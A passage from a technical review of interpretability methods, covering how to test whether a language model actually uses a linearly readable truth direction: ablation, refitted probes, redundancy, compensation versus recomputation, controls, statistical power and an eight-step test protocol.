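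Here "own" is the contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights, with a negative slope, and the other 16 moved with the core. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was at most 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

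One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows why this can look like repair. On true statements, its contribution went from −1.42 in ordinary runs, which opposes the right answer, to +0.47 after the swap, which supports it. A straight line between those values passes through about −0.5 at a dose of 0, so the neuron would still slightly oppose the right answer when the core carries no information about truth. It supports the right answer after the swap because it opposes the core, and the core is now wrong.

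A backup that switched on when the core failed should stay level over small reductions in the dose and then rise. The straight lines are good evidence against this, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well. The pretrained versions of the models show the same pattern, so chat training did not create it. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name-copying task followed the law, all as counterweights. This suggests that the original backup heads were also opposing the main heads before any ablation. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is far higher, but it measures something different, and swapping a value does not necessarily shorten the vector the way deleting it does.

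The study covers one task and one answer position, and it intervened on individual neurons, not on a difference-of-means direction. Choosing components by their vocabulary probably affected the ratio of 52 to 16. But the results help in interpreting ablation nulls, because a counterweight that gets its information only from the core cannot keep answers correct once the core is neutralised. If the core adds 4 to the margin and the counterweight subtracts 1, neutralising the core removes both contributions, and the margin falls from 3 to 0. The drop of 3 understates the core's contribution of 4, but the model's answers still fall to chance.

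If the answers stay correct, something else must be supplying the truth value. After the swap in Llama, the margin on true statements was 1.44, and disabling the featured counterweight neuron lowered it only to 1.42. In Gemma, disabling the neuron described above lowered the margin from 1.55 to 1.08. So compensation by a single neuron accounts for a fair part of the surviving margin in Gemma and almost none in Llama.

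### Preventing a concept from re-entering

An experimenter can hold a representation fixed for the rest of the run to test whether a later layer has rewritten it, as the July 2026 study of Claude did. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated a direction that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They call the space of sparse combinations of these directions the J-space.

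The researchers then computed an overall vector for each of many concepts and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They had the model think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they replaced the concept it had chosen with another. Swapping the inside parts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainders.

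The remainder may have produced that 5% by influencing the answer directly, or later layers may have used it to write the concept back into the J-space. The researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-space readings at their values from an ordinary run, at every token and layer, and the effect fell to zero. In the implanted-thought experiment, the same procedure reduced the remainder's small effect almost to zero. This is strong evidence that the remainder acted through later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

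For truth, an experimenter could ablate r at one layer and token, then hold the later readings along r halfway between the class means, using a direction fitted at each layer. If the model still answers honestly after the first step but not after the second, it was relying on truth values that later components wrote along r. Those components might have written the same values in the ordinary run, so this result alone wouldn't be evidence of self-repair. If the model answers honestly after both steps, the truth value either reaches the output along other directions or isn't needed.

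### Telling the routes apart

Parallel storage, recomputation and compensation can all preserve the same answer. They differ in where truth is readable after the ablation and in whether later components change what they contribute:

| | Truth readable elsewhere right after the ablation | Truth readable in later layers | Later components' contributions as the dose falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel storage | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
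| Recomputation | No | Yes | Unchanged |
| Compensation | Either | Yes, if answers survive | Change to offset the loss |

Recomputation doesn't change a layer's contribution, because a layer that compares Chicago's country with Canada also does so in an ordinary run. To distinguish recomputation from parallel storage, the experimenter needs new probes at every token immediately after the ablation, including probes for other directions in the edited vector. If those probes perform at chance but probes at later layers do better, the model has computed truth again from other information. Blocking later heads from attending to "Chicago" and "Canada" should then stop the recovery, unless earlier layers have already copied both countries elsewhere. A sensible control is to block attention to the same number of unrelated tokens.

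*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for compensating components by ablating the main components first and then measuring how much more the others matter. For example, if ablating a later head normally lowers the margin by 0.2 but lowers it by 1.5 once the truth direction is gone, that head is a good candidate for a backup. A counterweight could produce a similar increase, so the experimenter should repeat the measurement at several doses between the ordinary reading and the neutral one. A steady change suggests a counterweight that was active all along, while a sudden rise below some dose suggests a backup that switches on.

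## What an unchanged result shows about necessity, and how to test it

An unchanged result after ablation can show that a model didn't need some information only if that information was unavailable when the model answered. The original probe's failure after the ablation doesn't show that the information was gone, because any probe stops working once its own direction is removed. To look for remaining information, the experimenter can run a refit check, which means recording the ablated activations, training a new probe on them, and testing it on statements that neither probe has seen.

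### Four possible outcomes

The refitted probe either recovers truth or doesn't, and the model's answers either change or don't.

| Refitted probe | Honest answers | What the experimenter can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers truth | Unchanged | The model does not need this direction for this task | Whether it needs truth |
| Recovers truth | Get worse | The model is fragile to the loss of this direction | Whether it could do the task without truth |
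| At chance | Unchanged | The model does not need linearly readable truth at this site | Whether it uses a nonlinear encoding, other tokens or later layers |
| At chance | Get worse | The answers probably depend on linearly readable truth at this site, if matched controls do little harm | Whether the edit also deleted something else the model needed |

Jiang uses an activation that holds two exact copies of a signal to explain how a model's answers can get worse while truth stays readable. If later layers read the first copy and the experimenter deletes it, the model fails, but a new probe can still read the second copy. Jiang concludes that neither a large drop in performance nor a drop near zero shows whether the model needed the information. That is right, but a large drop is still fair evidence that the model normally uses the deleted direction, provided that deleting other directions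 doesn't cause a similar drop.

The refit check can miss remaining information if the new probe has too little data. In the earlier example with 1,024 coordinates, ablating a direction estimated from 1,000 statements per class left enough information for a 75% accurate probe. A difference of means refitted to fresh statements would be about 56% accurate with 50 statements per class, about 60% with 200, and 73% with 5,000. An experimenter who used only 50 per class might well conclude that the information had been erased.

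### Jiang's experiments on small networks

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks in which the right answer at each step depends on all the symbols so far. In Parity, the network reads zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. In S3, each symbol swaps or rotates three objects, and the network outputs which of the six possible orders they are in. In Dyck, it outputs how deeply the brackets are nested. The networks had four layers and 128 dimensions. One was a transformer, and the other four (LSTM, GRU, Mamba and Mamba-2) update a running state as they read. Jiang trained each network four times on each task, with different random seeds.

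After Jiang ablated a probe's direction, a refitted probe was about as accurate as the original. For the transformer on Dyck, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after, and for Mamba on Parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On Parity and S3, the networks themselves lost between 0% and 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy after the ablation. Such a small loss would usually pass for evidence that they didn't use the information the probe read.

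Jiang then deleted one probe direction after another until a new probe was at chance, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. The last two columns below give the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost:

| Task and network | Directions deleted | Accuracy of a new probe | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (chance 0.50), transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
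| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| S3 (chance 0.17), transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| S3, Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| S3, LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| S3, GRU | 100 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

The loss is between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten rows. Jiang concludes that the networks rely on these representations and that the earlier zeros came from the method.

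The second conclusion is very well supported. In eight of the ten rows, Jiang made the deletions after the last layer, where only the output stage remains. The network's answer has to come from the vector at that point, because nothing else reaches the output. An ablation there that lowers performance by at most 4.9% is therefore a false negative, and later layers or other tokens can't explain the small effect.

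The large losses are also less informative because of where the deletion was made. Jiang erased the label that the network was about to output, and doing that just before the output stage should destroy the answer in almost any network. This differs from erasing a truth value several layers before a language model answers, because the model might or might not use that value.

The erasure was also often incomplete. In seven of the ten rows, it reached the limit of 100 directions in at least some networks before a probe fell to chance. A new probe could still read Parity from the LSTM with 86% accuracy, although the network had lost nearly all its performance. By Jiang's own argument, that result shows fragility rather than necessity. The cleanest cases are the two Mamba-2 rows, where new probes were near chance, the networks failed, and random deletions had almost no effect.

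Even the random control is a weaker test than it looks. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, 22% of the reading along any given direction, which could be enough for a network that responds to the sign of a clean signal. The control shows that losing 100 dimensions isn't harmful in itself, but it doesn't show what happens when a network loses some other specific piece of information.

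In one Mamba network trained on Parity, Jiang deleted 23 directions, after which a new probe was 51.4% accurate, yet the network answered as well as before. This was the only case where an erasure that was complete according to the probe had no effect. The deletion was after the last layer, so the network must still have been reading the answer from the edited vector somehow, and the result doesn't show that the information was unnecessary. Perhaps the vector's length still carried the answer and the final normalisation step made it usable, or a simple threshold rule worked where logistic regression failed. In either case, the refit check would have missed information the network could still use, which is some reason to try a nonlinear probe before declaring anything erased.

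#### Larger networks, and what the study leaves out

On Dyck, deleting 100 random directions did so much damage that Jiang compared the networks after 32 deletions. The transformer then lost 0.83 of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 0.04 when the directions were random. The LSTM and GRU lost 0.28 and 0.14 when the directions were random, so the evidence for those two networks is weaker.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on Parity and deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. Pythia-160M lost 0.71 and Mamba-130M lost 0.89, while random deletions caused losses of less than 0.03. But across Parity and Dyck, only 4 of the 16 pretrained networks reached chance before the limit. Losses varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

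None of these tasks concerns truth, and Jiang ablated probe directions instead of differences of means. Jiang also reports in an appendix that ablating the probe direction on Parity lowered Mamba's performance by 19% and the transformer's by 32%, which is hard to reconcile with the 0% to 4.9% in the main text. The refit results are more dependable than any single figure for how much ablation lowered performance.

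#### Why the number of deletions does not count copies

For a property with two values, such as Parity or truth, the number of deletions can't show how many copies of the signal exist. By the equal-means theorem, deleting the exact difference of means once defeats every logistic probe, however many copies there are. So 66 or 100 deletions don't show that there are 66 or 100 copies, and they don't establish Jiang's claim that 768 channels "hold the target far more redundantly than 128 do".

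As in the earlier example of five probes that all read one signal, the number of rounds depends mostly on how closely each probe aligns with what is left of the difference of means. If the cosine between them is 0.5 in every round, 23 rounds shrink a single signal to 4% of its original size, while a cosine of 0.3 requires 70 rounds for the same reduction.

### How redundancy produces false negatives

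Before the current work on truth directions, *Amnesic Probing* proposed erasing a property and watching the model's behaviour to find out whether the model uses that property. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property for its main task, so inferring use from readability was an error. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) warned of the opposite error, in which an experimenter finds no effect and wrongly infers that the model doesn't use the property.

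The error can happen when an activation holds two copies of a sentence's grammatical structure and the probe uses one while the model uses the other.

Researchers looked for redundancy in BERT by splitting its 768-number vectors in half. They estimated how much information each half held about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The halves held 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the whole vector held 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the total would have been close to 4.8, so much of the information is present in both.

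This is good evidence of redundancy across coordinates, but it doesn't show that BERT has more than one direction for depth. A single direction usually has non-zero entries in nearly every coordinate, so each half of the vector gives a noisier reading of the same quantity. The two halves would overlap in the same way if there were only one direction.

Tucker and colleagues proposed dropout probes as a remedy. During training, they set a new random subset of the probe's inputs to zero for each batch, so the probe can't depend on one copy and has to spread its weight over all the informative inputs. They tested this on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall", where one reading calls for "was" and the other for "were". Editing BERT's activations towards one reading should make the matching verb more likely. Edits made using ordinary probes for word depth had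 little or no effect, while those using probes trained with 40% dropout had a much larger effect. Tests with dropout probes also showed signs that some fine-tuned models use grammar, where tests with earlier probes had shown none.

*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same lead author, had more mixed results outside language. Probe-guided edits raised an image classifier's accuracy from about 51% to 53% without dropout and to 54% with it. For simulated cars at a junction, dropout made no significant difference.

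For truth, which has only two values, deleting the difference of means removes more of the information than deleting a dropout probe's direction. In the earlier example of a clean copy and a noisy copy, deleting the best classifier's direction left a refitted probe about 97% accurate. A dropout probe, here a least-squares probe trained with half its inputs randomly removed, weights the copies about 1.5 to 1, and deleting its direction lowers the refitted probe's accuracy to 74%. Deleting the difference of means lowers it to 50%. A dropout probe is more useful for a property with no obvious pair of classes, such as grammatical structure.

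#### Testing causes that back each other up

Redundancy is a case of what philosophers call overdetermination. Asking what would happen without each cause in turn makes both look irrelevant, just as a lamp that can run on either of two batteries stays lit when you remove only one.

Suppose a model answers correctly whenever at least one of two truth readings is intact:

| Readings ablated | Accuracy |
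|---|---|
| Neither | 95% |
| First only | 95% |
| Second only | 95% |
| Both | 50% |

Ablating either reading alone has no effect, but ablating both has an effect of 45 points. The model therefore needs at least one of the readings, but neither one in particular. An experimenter can find this out only by ablating the two together.

Ten candidate readings have 1,013 combinations of two or more, so it is quicker to ablate all ten and then restore each one on its own. If accuracy returns to 95% when only the first is restored, and also when only the fourth is, the model can use either.

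### When a change in behaviour misleads

An intervention can also change a model's answers for the wrong reason. Jiang cites a 2024 result by Makelov and co-workers showing that an edit can change the output as if a feature had changed, while acting through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, though later layers would respond to a nonzero value. True statements therefore have the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). If we replace a false statement's component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with a true statement's, the activation becomes (0, 1). Later layers then respond to the 1 in the second coordinate, and the model may switch its answer to "true", even though it has never used either coordinate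 to judge a statement.

Ablation can mislead in the same way. Deleting (1, 1)/√2 turns the true statement's activation into (0.5, −0.5) and the false one's into (−0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate now differs between them and is opposite in sign to the first, so the answers could get worse. An experimenter would then conclude that the direction was necessary, even though the ablation itself had created the effect.

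In this example, the second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means points along (1, 0) and avoids this problem. A direction that an optimiser chooses for its effect on the model's answers is not guaranteed to avoid it, and Yu and colleagues found their truth cones with this kind of search.

### Random and positive controls

A random direction is the most common control for an ablation, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* shows how useful this control can be. Ablating a difference-of-means direction more than halved the number of derails, in which Llama-3.3-70B asks for clarification instead of answering. Ablating a random direction had almost no effect on the number of derails. It clearly affected the model's computation, though, because it changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other.

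The study also checked that its direction was stable by estimating it separately on each half of the data. The two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82. A direction from a regularised regression separated the test items about as well, but its two estimates had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. If ablating that direction had changed nothing, a bad estimate would have been a likely explanation.

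However, one random direction per half is a weak control. With many random directions, the experimenter can estimate how often ablating a random one does as much damage as ablating the tested direction. Jiang used 500 for some tests, which allows p-values as low as 0.002.

Random directions should also match the truth direction in variance, since ablating a direction along which activations hardly vary barely changes them. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe's. This is feasible with 128 dimensions, but with 8,192, nearly all random directions have close to the average variance, so a truth direction with 20 times the average would have no match among them.

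Shuffling the labels gives a better control. The experimenter assigns "true" and "false" to the statements at random and recomputes the difference of means. The resulting direction doesn't encode truth, but it lies mostly along the directions in which activations vary most, because sampling error follows the covariance of the activations. The variance along it should be much closer to the variance along the original direction than a random vector's would be, though it may still need checking.

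#### Checking that the method can find an effect

A null result is more convincing if the same procedure has produced an effect where there had to be one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* ran this kind of positive control on Minerva-7B. It ablated the direction for the correct word at every token in a band of late layers, using 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The model still answered 17 of them correctly, compared with 113 when a random direction was ablated. Its sentences stayed mostly fluent but lost the name, as in "The Divine Comedy was written by an Italian author named Italian".

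The positive control shows that the ablation code works and that the chosen layers matter. It used word directions, so it doesn't validate the paper's null result for a truth probe. Ablating the probe's direction changed only 3 of the 25 replies, while ablating a random direction changed 7. This may be because activations barely vary along the probe's direction, in which case ablating it removed almost nothing.

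Ablating a direction at only one layer can miss its effect. *Steering the Language Axis* ablated the direction for output language in Qwen 3.5-2B, one layer at a time, on Chinese prompts. The share of Chinese characters in the output stayed at 0.89 when the ablation was at an early or middle layer, but fell to 0.18 when it was at the last layer.

A crude test can identify layers and tokens where no ablation could change the model's answer. The experimenter replaces the whole residual stream vector there with its average over all statements. If the model still answers correctly, the answer doesn't depend on anything that varies at those sites, so ablating one direction there was bound to leave it unchanged.

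### How large an effect could go unnoticed

Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 statements honestly before an ablation and 188 after it. Six answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The drop is 1 percentage point. Because the same statements appear in both conditions, its standard error depends on the answers that changed. With b = 6 changes for the worse, c = 4 for the better, and n = 200,

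standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −2 to +4 points. McNemar's test, which also uses only the changed answers, gives a p-value of 0.75.

The ablation may still have had a small effect despite that p-value. The data are compatible with a loss of 4 points, or 9% of the 45 points between the original accuracy and chance. If this direction had been the model's only source of the truth value, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%, which the experiment easily rules out.

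To claim that an effect is negligible, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a drop would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 2 points and ablation changes 5% of answers, about 1,900 statements would give an interval of 1 point either side of the estimate. So 200 statements are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but far too few to show that the effect is negligible.

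Related statements make the interval wider still. If the 200 statements include ten about each of 20 countries, and results within a country have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the interval is about 5 points either side. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* compares results fact by fact because each of its facts appears in five prompts. Its truth probe restored 0 of 25 answers, and even if those 25 were independent, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

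Some studies treat any result that fails a significance test as evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested 945 combinations of a model, a clinical task and a feature of the recordings. It counted a feature as used if erasing it lowered performance significantly, after correction for multiple tests, and by more than erasing a random subspace did. By this standard, the models used the feature in 648 cases. In another 199, which the study calls "encoded-only", the feature could be read from the activations but failed the test. This strict standard is sensible, but the 199 probably include cases where the model uses the feature slightly as well as cases where it ignores it.

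Power calculations show in advance which effects an experiment could miss. For a behaviour that one model shows on 30% of items and another never shows, *From Behavior to Mechanism* calculates that, at its strict threshold, a test with 20 items would detect the difference 1.7% of the time and a test with 50 items would detect it 92% of the time.

Measuring the model's margin on each statement is a more sensitive test than counting its right answers on the same statements. Suppose margins follow a normal distribution and 95% are positive. A fall in accuracy to 91%, which the experiment with 200 statements could not exclude, would mean that the average margin had shrunk by 19%. If the changes in margin caused by the ablation have a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the margins themselves, 200 statements are enough to measure the average change to within 2.5% of the average margin.

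### A test protocol for a truth direction

A full test starts by ablating one direction at a few sites and extends the ablation, step by step, to every encoding of truth the model could use. Each step supports a stronger claim than the last, so an experimenter who stops early should claim only what the completed steps support.

1. Choose a task where the answer word doesn't reveal whether the statement is true, for example by telling the model in half the prompts to use "True" to mean false. Confirm that the model can do it, and decide how large a drop would matter and how many statements are needed to detect it. At this point the experimenter can say only how often the model answers honestly on this task.

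2. Compute the difference of means from half the statements, including equal numbers of plain and negated ones, and test it on the other half. Check that the two halves give similar directions and that the activations vary along them. If so, truth is linearly readable at that layer and token, along a direction that the data can pin down.

3. Replace the whole vector at the chosen sites with its average, and separately steer along the truth direction there. If the first change damages the answers, the model uses something at these sites. If the second also changes them, later computation responds to this direction. If neither does, choose other sites.

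4. Ablate the direction, leaving the midpoint between the class means in its place, and compare the result with ablations of shuffled-label directions of similar variance. A clear drop that the controls don't produce is evidence that the model uses this direction at these sites. If the whole confidence interval lies below the limit set in step 1, the direction is not necessary there for this task.

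5. Train new probes on the ablated activations, using fresh statements, for each kind of statement separately. Include a small nonlinear probe. If any of them recovers truth, the result from step 4 applies only to the direction. If all of them fail with plenty of data, it applies to truth at these sites.

6. If truth is still readable, erase the difference of means for each kind of statement as well, and repeat the refit check until it fails. Delete the same number of shuffled-label directions as a control. If the answers survived step 4 but fail now, and the control is harmless, the model was relying on truth information outside the first direction. If they survive again, the model doesn't need readable truth at these sites.

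7. Extend the erasure to the other tokens and later layers, fitting each layer's directions with the earlier erasures in place so that self-repair or recomputation can't restore what was removed. At the final token, equalise the class means over all prompts together, because doing so separately for each meaning of "True" would delete the answer itself. If the model still answers honestly and the probes in the later layers fail too, it doesn't need linearly readable truth anywhere that the experimenter tested. This would be strong evidence that the answer never depended on what the probe reads.

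8. If the answers fail, restore the original reading along one direction while keeping everything else erased. If the answers recover, the loss of truth caused the failure and not some side effect of the erasure. Repeat this with each of the other erased directions. If two of them can each restore honest answers alone, and ablating either one alone does no harm, the model encodes truth redundantly and can use either copy.
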